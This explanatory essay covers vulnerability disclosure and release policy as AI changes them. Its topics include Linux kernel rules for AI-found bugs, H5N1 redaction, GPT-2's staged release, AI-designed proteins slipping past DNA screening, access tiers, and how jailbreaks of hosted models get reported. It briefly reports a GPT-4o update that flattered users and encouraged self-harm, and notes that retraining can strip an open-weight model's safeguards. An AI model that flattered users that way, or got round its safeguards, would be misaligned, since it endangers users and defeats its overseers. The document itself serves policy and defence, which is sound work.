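Some open-source groups are speeding up as well. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, moved its stable updates to a two-week cycle in September, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). On 1 December, Rudra (2026) reported in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that the kernel developers had rewritten their reporting rules, under which bugs found with AI get no embargo. But Fox (2026), writing for Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argued that the pace of AI does not remove the need for a process that depends on people and trust.

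Deadlines also put pressure on the people who set them. Anthropic admitted that it had not yet published some serious flaws that had passed its existing 90-day limit, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. It promised to include a patch or temporary fix with its reports where possible, much as Holt had asked, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch. Somebody still has to check and release each patch, and in a small project that is often the volunteer who received the report.

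## Publishing a finding without the means to use it

The kernel developers no longer try to keep AI-found bugs secret. Under the rule they adopted in May 2026, anyone who finds a bug with AI help must treat it as public and report it on the open mailing lists. The reporter mentions that a reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the flaw) exists but leaves it out, and maintainers who need it can ask for it privately. Through this partial publication, everyone learns that a problem exists and what kind it is, while only a few people get the part that makes misuse easy.

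### How the kernel developers arrived at the rule

The developers were short of time as well as worried about secrecy. In a message that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, Tarreau wrote that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier and now received five to ten a day. He added that most were correct, and that the list now received duplicate reports every day, as different people found the same bugs, which had never happened before.

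On 3 May Tarreau posted a revised draft of guidance on which bugs belonged on the private list. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over the kernel, replied three days later that he wanted to go further and make every AI-found security bug public. He argued that a bug anyone can find with ordinary AI tools isn't secret, and that handling it in private only makes it harder to fix.

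Tarreau thought this was "only 99.9% true". He had used such tools and knew that results depended on how a person worked with them, and even more on luck, so a reporter might occasionally find something that nobody else would. But the list had recently received up to three reports of the same bug within two days. He wanted an exception for the rare case but couldn't think how to word it, because most reporters believe they have done something exceptional. Taken literally, his figure would mean two to four truly unusual bugs a year at the current rate of reports.

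The developers then had to decide how much of a report should be public. Peter Zijlstra, another kernel developer, replied to Tarreau that people could safely post code that only crashes a machine, but not a full exploit. Anyone who had gone to the trouble of writing an exploit would use the private list. Torvalds, replying in the thread on Tarreau's draft, liked how clear-cut this distinction was, since it did not depend on reporters' opinions of their own bugs.

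Kroah-Hartman was more cautious. He agreed "violently" with Torvalds about making the bugs public, but he told Tarreau on 8 May that having a full reproducer in public was "not good". Tarreau answered him and half an hour later posted a draft in which he told reporters not to share any reproducer publicly, which is stricter than Zijlstra's line. Kroah-Hartman, signing as greg k-h (2026), approved it. In the final version, Tarreau credited the AI rule to "Linus and Greg". The documentation maintainer accepted that version on 12 May, six days after Torvalds had suggested the rule.

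The stricter version has a practical advantage, because Zijlstra's line would have required each reporter to judge whether a piece of code was a harmless demonstration or most of an attack, and many would have judged wrongly.

### The test for a security bug

The private list is only for urgent, easily exploited bugs that threaten many users by giving an attacker a capability they shouldn't have. The Linux kernel documentation suggests identifying such a bug by asking whether it crosses a trust boundary, meaning that it lets someone do what the system reserves for a more trusted person or program. The kernel trusts a device once it has loaded the device's driver, so Kroah-Hartman's usual example of a bug that fails this test is one involving a malicious device.

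A bug that nobody can reproduce also fails, on the reasoning that nobody could exploit it. That reasoning is true by definition, but a reporter's failure to reproduce the bug is weaker evidence, since a more skilled attacker might succeed.

An AI-found bug can meet every condition of the test and still belong on the public lists. In May, a reporter could therefore announce a serious flaw before anyone had written a fix. The developers changed the procedure in November. Reporters now send the fix and a description through the public process, and send the report and reproducer privately to the maintainers with a pointer to the fix (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). Rudra adds that nobody may post a reproducer to the public lists for any bug that could affect security, however they found the bug.

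Users are better off because they now hear of a flaw together with a possible remedy. Posting the fix publicly also improves it, because automated tests and reviewers examine it before anyone merges it. Reporters leave exploitation details out of the message that accompanies the fix, but Kaufman's small experiment suggests that AI models can often recognise a security fix from the code alone.

### Posting the exploit later

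The kernel developers set no date for releasing a reproducer, but Openwall expects exploits to become public eventually. A linux-distros reporter may leave an exploit out of the public description only if the exploit isn't essential to that description, and Openwall encourages them to post it 1 to 30 days later. The first post should state exactly when the exploit will follow. Openwall suggests a delay equal to the reporter's estimate of how long others would need to write an exploit independently.

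In a simple model, users install an update at random times, ten days after its release on average. If attackers need *R* days to write their own exploit, the share of users still unprotected at that point is e^(−R/10), which is about 25% if the work takes two weeks, 50% if it takes one week and 90% if it takes a day. Withholding the exploit for longer than *R* days protects no more users from those attackers, and defenders who want to test their systems with it have to keep waiting.

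The reporter has to guess *R*, which differs between a criminal gang and a student. But unlike the kernel's rule, the guess at least provides a reason for the secrecy and a date when it ends.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, biologists faced a harder version of the problem, with a finding that nobody could patch. The H5N1 strain of bird flu spreads easily among birds but rarely between people. Gottron and Shea (2012), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, count 604 confirmed human cases by May 2012, 357 of them fatal. Two groups with US government funding, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, had separately produced forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets to study how flu might spread between people. Kawaoka submitted his paper to *Nature*, and Fouchier submitted his to *Science*.

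The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both papers. The board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed and passed this advice to the authors and journals, who were free to ignore it. The government also promised, in its 20 December *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), to set up a secure way for people with a legitimate need to see the missing details.

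Redaction was a reasonable compromise only if that promise could be kept, because some of those details might help protect people. Some experts thought that health officials could look for the same mutations in wild viruses and get early warning of a pandemic. Others doubted that existing surveillance was good enough. Gottron and Shea also report a worry that focusing on these mutations might lead researchers to miss others just as dangerous.

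More than three months later, the promised system still did not exist. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) called the need for one critical and said that many of the open questions were legal. The US government blocked publication of basic research only when it classified the work, which left little between secrecy and openness. According to iGEM, the Netherlands also applied export controls to early drafts of Fouchier's paper, so sending the details to another country became a legal matter. Many of the people who most needed the details were in other countries where the virus was endemic. NSABB worried that the United States would seem to be withholding health information from those countries, which might then become less willing to cooperate.

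The dangerous part of the finding was also difficult to separate from the useful part. According to iGEM, the Dutch concern was more about the precise mutations than the method, and surveillance teams would have looked for those same mutations. Software users can install a fix without seeing the exploit, but there was no harmless version of the flu data that surveillance teams could have used instead.

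In January 2012, the authors and other flu researchers agreed to suspend certain H5N1 experiments for 60 days (NIH, 2012). The authors then presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February and revised their papers. WHO advised full publication, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It unanimously backed publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New information had also persuaded them that the data might help surveillance. The minority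 thought Fouchier's paper directly enabled misuse, and that its benefits would probably take longer to arrive. According to a headline listed in CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, one member said officials had stacked the deck.

Even then, the board asked that Fouchier's paper leave out any additional information that would let someone make a virus with both properties. The Scientist reported in April that the NIH director and the health secretary had accepted the board's advice. The journals published the papers in May and June.

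Without a sharing system, redaction would have kept the details from the people who track flu as well as from anyone who wanted to misuse them. Nobody can tell how much the lack of a system affected the vote, because the papers and the evidence had also changed.

### What machine-learning researchers leave out

Machine-learning researchers usually have no such board and decide for themselves what to withhold. In one case that iGEM described to the biodefence commission in 2022, an American company that used machine learning to develop drugs worked with experts from a national defence laboratory to publish a paper showing that someone could misuse such tools to design new chemical weapons. They left out key information about their method. However, the main hazard was the idea, and iGEM thought the paper was still risky because it proved that the approach worked and advertised it to people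 who might not have considered it.

The researchers who tested how much language models helped novices with biology tasks also withheld operational detail, but readers probably lost less from the omission. The main result is a comparison of how well people performed, and a policymaker can use it without knowing how to do the tasks. But other researchers would find it harder to repeat the study or judge whether the tasks were a fair test.

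Some machine-learning findings are easier than others to publish without the means to use them. A large dataset or a long training run may be expensive to replace, so withholding it can delay misuse. But a jailbreak may be only a few lines long, and a description detailed enough to help other researchers may also let a reader write a new one.

### When AI can rebuild the missing part

Partial publication delays misuse only if the missing part is hard to rebuild. Software exploits are becoming much easier to rebuild. Anthropic asked two of its models to write working exploits for Firefox flaws that the older model had found and Mozilla had patched. The older model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

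In November, a team of OpenAI's AI agents wrote 1,169 working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026). The run cost $1.21 million, or about $1,035 per exploit. This is a rough guide to what an attacker would spend, because it includes finding the flaws and writing patches, and an attacker who started from a public description could skip much of the search. The agents used an unreleased model specialised in security, so most attackers could not have done this in November, but they may soon have something similar.

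Still, the agents triggered 1,724 suspected flaws but wrote full-control exploits for only 948. Duplicates and less serious bugs may explain part of the gap. The rest would suggest that Zijlstra was right to distinguish triggering a flaw from exploiting it.

The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that AI-found bugs are nearly always public already. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* that people were publicly discussing a third of the flaws. Other finders may have privately reported some of the remaining two-thirds, or kept them for their own use. But a third is far below 99.9%, and a finder with an unusually capable model has a better case for secrecy than the kernel's rule allows.

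### What defenders lose

Withholding a reproducer makes a finding harder to check. The kernel developers tell people to seriously question an AI-generated report if its reproducer doesn't work. Someone who reads only the public description can't apply that test and has to trust that a maintainer has. Distributions that add individual fixes to older kernels have a similar problem, since they need a way to confirm that each fix works there too.

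A public exploit can help defenders, but it also carries considerable risk. According to *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026), in an October case the Zero Day Initiative sent six reports of Linux flaws to maintainers and public mailing lists. One included a working exploit, although the kernel developers had not yet merged a fix. TuxCare, a company that supports Linux systems, ran the exploit and confirmed that it worked on nine releases of four distributions. Users of those releases then knew they were exposed, but any attacker who had copied the code knew it too. Two days after the last report was sent, AlmaLinux had a patched kernel in testing but had not released it for general use.

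For another unpatched flaw in the batch, the public could see only the report's title. This gave attackers much less information, but defenders could not run the same kind of test. No attacks using any of the six flaws were known by 24 October, so there is no way to tell which approach did more harm. TuxCare could have tested just as well with a private copy of the exploit, if somebody had decided beforehand which outside testers should receive one.

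## Staged release and access tiers

In a staged release, a developer publishes a model, tool or dataset in steps and watches for misuse between them. An access tier is a level of access, for example to an exploit, open only to people who meet conditions stated beforehand. Everyone can eventually get the same material through a staged release, while access tiers give different people different material, possibly permanently.

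The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, treats staged release and access tiers as separate choices in its advice on publishing. It says researchers can also announce a release date in advance, as with an embargo, or wait for an event, such as learning that another group is about to publish similar work. The coalition expects these methods to make misuse harder and give other people time to prepare, but not to prevent misuse permanently.

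### GPT-2

OpenAI carried out the best-known staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. In February it described the full model but published only a much smaller version, because it worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It released the larger versions over the following nine months.

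| Date in 2019 | Size of the newly public version |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Between stages, OpenAI checked public forums for signs of misuse and tracked other groups' attempts to build similar models. It also gave four research institutions early access to larger versions, so the staged release included a small access tier.

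In November OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of people misusing GPT-2, only discussions of misuse on public forums. Researchers at Cornell University had asked readers to rate how credible the model's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. By this measure, releasing the full model after the 774-million version seemed to add little danger. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone.

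Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger for publicity. Some also complained that outsiders could not check claims about a model they did not have. The delay could only work if nobody else built an equivalent model. Two days after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer scientists from Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, which had cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI withheld its own version for another eleven weeks.

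A stage with no reported serious misuse is also fairly weak evidence that the next one will be safe. Suppose serious misuse of a newly released version is discovered once a year on average. The chance of seeing any during a three-month stage is then only 22% (1 − e^(−0.25)), so most developers would see none and move to the next stage. A larger model may also enable kinds of misuse that nobody would attempt with a smaller one.

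### Why the stages must come first

OpenAI could have stopped at any time before 5 November, but it could not have taken back the versions it had already published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two more recent OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosts. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Even if OpenAI had stopped distributing it, existing copies would have kept working.

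Built-in safeguards do not solve the problem, because users can switch off an open-weight model's filters and retrain it to help with harmful requests. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences against such retraining have lasted only several hundred training steps when attacked by outside testers. Even if a model withstood thousands of steps, retraining it might take an attacker only a few minutes and cost tens of dollars.

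A developer therefore has to learn as much as possible before publishing the weights. It can start with a small group of testers, or let customers retrain the model on the developer's own servers. The developer would usually leave this retraining unrestricted, since the aim is to find out what people would do with the weights. It can also split the model between the user's computer and the developer's server, but this is slow, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

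Developers can also retrain a model for harmful purposes themselves and measure how dangerous it becomes. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this before release. Such a test doesn't depend on someone discovering misuse within three months, so it is surprising that more developers have not published one.

### A flaw in DNA screening

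In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used openly available AI tools to redesign a well-known toxin in thousands of ways, and asked DNA suppliers to run the results through their screening software. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), virtually all the sequences passed the screening at four companies. A White House biosecurity official who saw the draft told Horvitz that he probably wouldn't want to distribute it.

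The researchers followed software security practice and told the people who could fix the problem. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz describes ten months of confidential work with suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. The group extended the test from one toxin to 72 proteins to make sure the fixes would work on more than the first example. Horvitz recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that in about July 2024 the group told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw and where to get the updated software. A preprint followed in December, and *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in October 2025.

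Ten months is a very long embargo by the standards of linux-distros or Project Zero. The design tools were public, so somebody else could have found the flaw in the meantime. But the suppliers had no fix at first, and a customer who learned of the flaw could have exploited it immediately.

Before the fixes, some screening programs flagged hardly any of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. Afterwards, The Tech reported, the programs caught almost all of the potentially hazardous ones. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. The fixes also don't help at companies that never install them or don't screen at all. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the suppliers, wants researchers to repeat the exercise every six months, because the design tools in the study were already two years old when the paper came out.

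### Who may have the data

The team still had to decide what to publish. Some of the experts it consulted wanted it to publish everything so that people could build better defences, while others thought the details were too dangerous to share. *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work.

The H5N1 papers were in a similar position in 2012, when the US government had promised a system for sharing the missing details but had not built one. This time the researchers set up the system before publication, with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation.

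Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said on the Microsoft Research podcast that the team considered how much each item would help someone who wanted to do harm, beyond what was already public. Much of the material turned out to add little, and the final paper includes a lot that the preprint left out. The team put the rest into three tiers. The first contains the redesigned sequences, which would save an attacker the trouble of generating them. The second adds a record of which sequences the screening software caught, and the third contains the full code.

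Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides who gets access, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality promise. Applicants without an institution can still qualify if they give a good reason for not having one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why, and they can reply if they disagree.

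Alexanian also co-wrote the study in which experts gave the same iGEM projects very different risk ratings. This committee may be no more consistent than those experts, but an applicant who receives written reasons at least knows which objection to answer.

The arrangement also allows restrictions to be removed if the risk falls, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to fund it permanently, which most open communities could not afford to copy. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes an unnamed organisation with very similar data that expected to pay lawyers and spend staff time on every applicant.

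### Gated repositories

Hugging Face offers an access tier that takes much less work to run. The owner of a model or dataset can "gate" its repository, so anyone can read the description but must request access to the files. Applicants need a Hugging Face account and share their username and email address with the owner. The owner can also ask for other details, such as their employer or intended use, and require them to accept a licence. Owners can approve each request themselves or let the site approve everyone automatically.

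Automatic approval gives a model's owner little more than a list of email addresses. Reviewing requests by hand is closer to vetting, but a volunteer maintainer has few ways to check what a stranger writes on a form.

Once someone has downloaded a model's files, the licence is the main obstacle to sharing them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied, and about a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Even if each recipient is very unlikely to leak a model, the risk adds up across a hundred recipients, and a single leak makes the model fully public.

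Carter and Butchello recommend that licences for riskier biological tools forbid any further sharing, and that recipients sign them instead of clicking a box. A signature may make an honest researcher more careful, but it won't do much to stop someone who plans to leak a tool's files anonymously. Carter and Butchello also suggest letting people use a model on a protected server that prevents downloads. This is much safer, since the owner can cancel a stolen password, but someone has to pay for the computers.

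### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used hosted access on a large scale in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. It wanted defenders to use the model to find and fix software flaws first. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

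Most open-source maintainers do not work for such organisations. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, Anthropic dealt with them through the Linux Foundation and its Alpha-Omega security project, which gave access to named maintainers under contract. Volunteers therefore did not have to negotiate with Anthropic. In May, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, announced that Mythos had found a vulnerability in curl.

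The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* also lists money for maintainers, with $2.5 million going to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The total is 4% of the maximum value of the credits. Credits help people find more flaws, but many small projects already lack the people to fix the ones they know about.

By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its entry requirements.

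Independent developers unknown to any foundation probably encountered Mythos mostly through bug reports. Anthropic itself used the model to search open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. By Anthropic's first update, security firms and its own staff had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws, but only 1,094 to be as serious as the model had estimated. A maintainer who received these reports unchecked would have found about one in ten false, and more than a third either false or overrated.

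With access to the model, those developers could have checked its findings and tested their own fixes. Anthropic's figures count flaws and partner organisations, so they do not show how many independent developers wanted access but could not get it.

### Proposals for tiered models

Carter and Butchello propose a general system with four risk levels for AI tools in biology. They would require less of people who use a tool through an API, which connects them to a model the developer hosts, than of people who download it.

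| Risk of the tool | Who may download it | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| Medium | Those who also have a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Those with a specific project that needs it | Those who also have a reason to use it |

The difference makes sense because a host can watch for unusual requests, cut off a user, and keep the safeguards in place. Hosting may also help more people than a download would, since many biologists lack the computers or skills to run a large model.

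Others would apply tiers at different points. Crook and Pannu (2026) propose five "Biosecurity Data Levels" for the data that developers use to train biological models. Controlling the data could prevent some dangerous models from being built, but it would not help once the data were public. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a system like that of banks, which check customers' identities and then watch for suspicious transactions. Researchers would need a verified identity and an accountable institution, and the provider would screen the model's output and monitor behaviour over time.

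*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that the openness of general-purpose models depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open to everyone, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones. If a powerful model exceeded a safety threshold but was clearly useful to science, only credentialed researchers could download it. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights. The proposal leaves AI safety institutes and outside specialists to work out the thresholds.

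Özcan and colleagues take the idea of credentialed downloads from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which share sensitive data with approved researchers. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because leaked medical records mainly harm the people they describe, whereas a leaked model could help an attacker harm anyone.

Tiers also lose much of their value if another developer publishes a similar model. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had meanwhile released an open-weight model that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure the same danger, but the contrast shows how little one cautious developer can achieve alone. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If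 that is right, a tier that only one company enforces may delay access to similar capabilities by less than a year.

### Who gets left out

Access tiers tend to favour people backed by institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, for example, invites applications from organisations and asks them to describe themselves and their intended uses. Several experts told Carter and Butchello that tests of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer organisations, particularly those in the Global South. An amateur with no organisation would find such tests even harder to pass.

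Access checks could turn away many honest people. If one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, a check that catches 90% of malicious applicants but also rejects 5% of honest ones would turn away about 55 honest people for every malicious one it stopped. That might be worthwhile for a tool that could help someone start a pandemic, but it would be hard to justify for a jailbreak that a company will block next week.

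Carter and Butchello suggest several ways to reduce the bias. For low-risk tools, membership in a relevant group could count in place of a job, which would help people who work in community labs. At higher levels, applicants could list publications or conference appearances, and the reviewer could accept a reasonable explanation from those who had neither. One expert wanted a person to assess these answers, because automatic checks would probably reject anyone with an unusual background.

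Vouching can also help. The Linux Foundation could identify maintainers whom Anthropic had never heard of, and linux-distros has long admitted volunteer projects based on their public work. But people who are new to a field have no track record and may not know anyone who can vouch for them.

Identity checks are a more basic problem for pseudonymous contributors. At the medium and high levels, Carter and Butchello would have reviewers speak to applicants or check their government identification. *Know Your Scientist* explains that providers want to verify identities because monitoring can reveal suspicious behaviour but can't lead investigators to an unidentified person. A long record under one pseudonym shows skill and commitment, but it doesn't rule out malicious intent, since Jia Tan had such a record before the XZ backdoor.

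Some people have good reasons not to give their names. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that scientists might fear intimidation or funding cuts because of their research interests. A trusted intermediary could check a contributor's identity and tell the provider only that the person had passed. This would keep the contributor's identity from the provider, though a leak at the intermediary could still expose it. It would be easier to arrange for hosted access than for downloads.

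The objection about power is harder to answer. Some of the world's largest technology companies were among the first to use Mythos, while their smaller competitors had to wait. The Partnership on AI also warns that a company might present a restrictive release policy as responsible when its real purpose is to protect intellectual property. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

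Letting an independent body decide who gets access, as Microsoft did with IBBIS, removes some of the conflict of interest. Publishing the criteria and the number of applicants refused also helps outsiders see whom a tier excludes. But a developer that hosts a model can still change the rules or withdraw access at any time, and researchers who depend on the model may hesitate to criticise its developer.

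## Reporting jailbreaks and other flaws in AI models

The volunteer who found a jailbreak on a public chat server needed only an ordinary account with each company whose model the jailbreak worked on. Those companies host their models and can change them, so coordinated disclosure ought to work reasonably well. The first difficulty would be finding out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many people who study AI flaws had never heard of the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that flaw reporting for AI is decades behind flaw reporting for software.

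### Why developers treat jailbreaks differently from bugs

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no reporting channel. Eleven companies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted reports of them. But policies accepted reports 91% of the time when the flaw broke an ordinary security rule, for instance by exposing another customer's data. A company's security team will therefore probably take a report of a jailbreak that also breaks such a rule, so finders should check whether theirs does.

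The companies gave several reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be infeasible. Meta excluded problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, and OpenAI argued that model security issues are not separate flaws it can fix directly. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish security holes, which need a fix, from risks of abuse, which are often part of a useful feature. The company should protect such a feature from large-scale misuse but does not necessarily have to switch it off.

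These arguments have some merit. A software bug usually sits in particular lines of code, and once the maintainers fix them, the input that triggered the bug no longer does. A jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and nobody can trace it to a particular line. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but either may miss a reworded version or block harmless requests.

Google's point about the user's own session is weaker. It makes sense for flaws that would harm other account holders, but someone who gets weapon instructions from a model can hurt people who have never used it.

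### Whom to tell

The right place to report a jailbreak depends on the developer and the kind of harm. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both have found universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, and Barton-Cooper has had trouble reporting his own, so they are well informed but not neutral.

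Several of the routes are bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. The table gives the terms as the companies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave, described them in the summer of 2026.

| Developer | Kind of jailbreak | Route | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cyberattacks, using Fable 5 | Public programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; the finder agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic and may tell other developers |
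| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Bounty, by application | Confidentiality agreement, which covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
| OpenAI | Biological weapons | Private bounty, by application | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak; confidentiality agreement covering prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| OpenAI | Most others | Form for reporting content | Generally no reward |
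| Google | All | Feedback tools inside each product | No reward and no way to track the report |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | All | Email | Outside the company's bounty programme |

OpenAI also launched a public bounty for safety problems in March (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are out of scope, although the company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. The programme accepts reports of a related attack, in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time.

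In July OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. In the previous round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), participants had to find one prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI bounty because it considers a reward programme the wrong format for problems with content, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* adds that its feedback tools automatically record details such as the model version. This helps because developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the version and how the model was accessed, and most forms ask only for the model's name. But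 when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools, they could flag a bad answer but not explain the method that had produced it, and nobody acknowledged their report.

Suppose the volunteer's jailbreak gets models from all four companies to help with cyberattacks. The volunteer should keep the jailbreak text off the public channel and record which models and versions it works on, when, and how often. The next step is to submit it to Anthropic through HackerOne, to OpenAI through the content form, to Google through the product and to SpaceXAI by email. Each report falls under a different set of terms.

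A jailbreak that helps with biological weapons is harder to report, because the specialised routes at OpenAI and Anthropic require an application and a confidentiality agreement. A volunteer who is turned down or refuses to sign has to use a general form or address instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether someone who has signed with one company may report the same jailbreak to another. Anyone whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has reason to settle that question before signing.

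### Protection from bans and lawsuits

Trying to get harmful answers out of a model usually breaks the developer's usage policy, so the company could close the tester's account or take legal action. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside testers.

American security researchers have had some protection since 2022, when the Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, says the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A test for harmful answers may not look much like a test for a security flaw.

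On 20 January HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research, a standard promise that companies can add to their programmes. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue good-faith researchers and to support them if somebody else does. According to HackerOne, the company cannot withdraw the protection retroactively or decide alone what counts as good faith.

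Each company must opt in to this promise, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default in new programmes. Opting in also doesn't change which flaws a programme accepts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing protections may not clearly cover jailbreaks that a programme excludes. HackerOne describes the promise as protection from legal action, so it may not prevent an account ban.

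The volunteer can reduce the risk by reading the programme's terms before testing further, doing only enough to show that the jailbreak works, and staying away from other people's accounts and data. Sexual images of children need special care, because possessing them or submitting them as evidence may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this.

Pseudonymous members also have fewer places to report flaws, because only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allowed anonymous reports. Two of these were Anthropic's HackerOne programme and CERT/CC, the centre that coordinates software disclosures.

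### What happens to the report

The developer first tries to reproduce the jailbreak and decides how serious it is, often using criteria it does not publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing for a company that advertises its safeguards. They also repeat an argument by legal scholars that a written record of a risk might later help somebody sue for negligence, which gives a company a reason not to reply. This motive is plausible, but they have no evidence that it explains any particular company's failure to reply.

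In the summer Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the full score on the last measure, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero.

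Scoring public jailbreaks as more dangerous is sensible, because more people can use them. But a jailbreak reported privately may then get a lower score, and perhaps a slower response, than the same jailbreak posted on social media. Anthropic could correct for this, since it can raise a score but not lower it.

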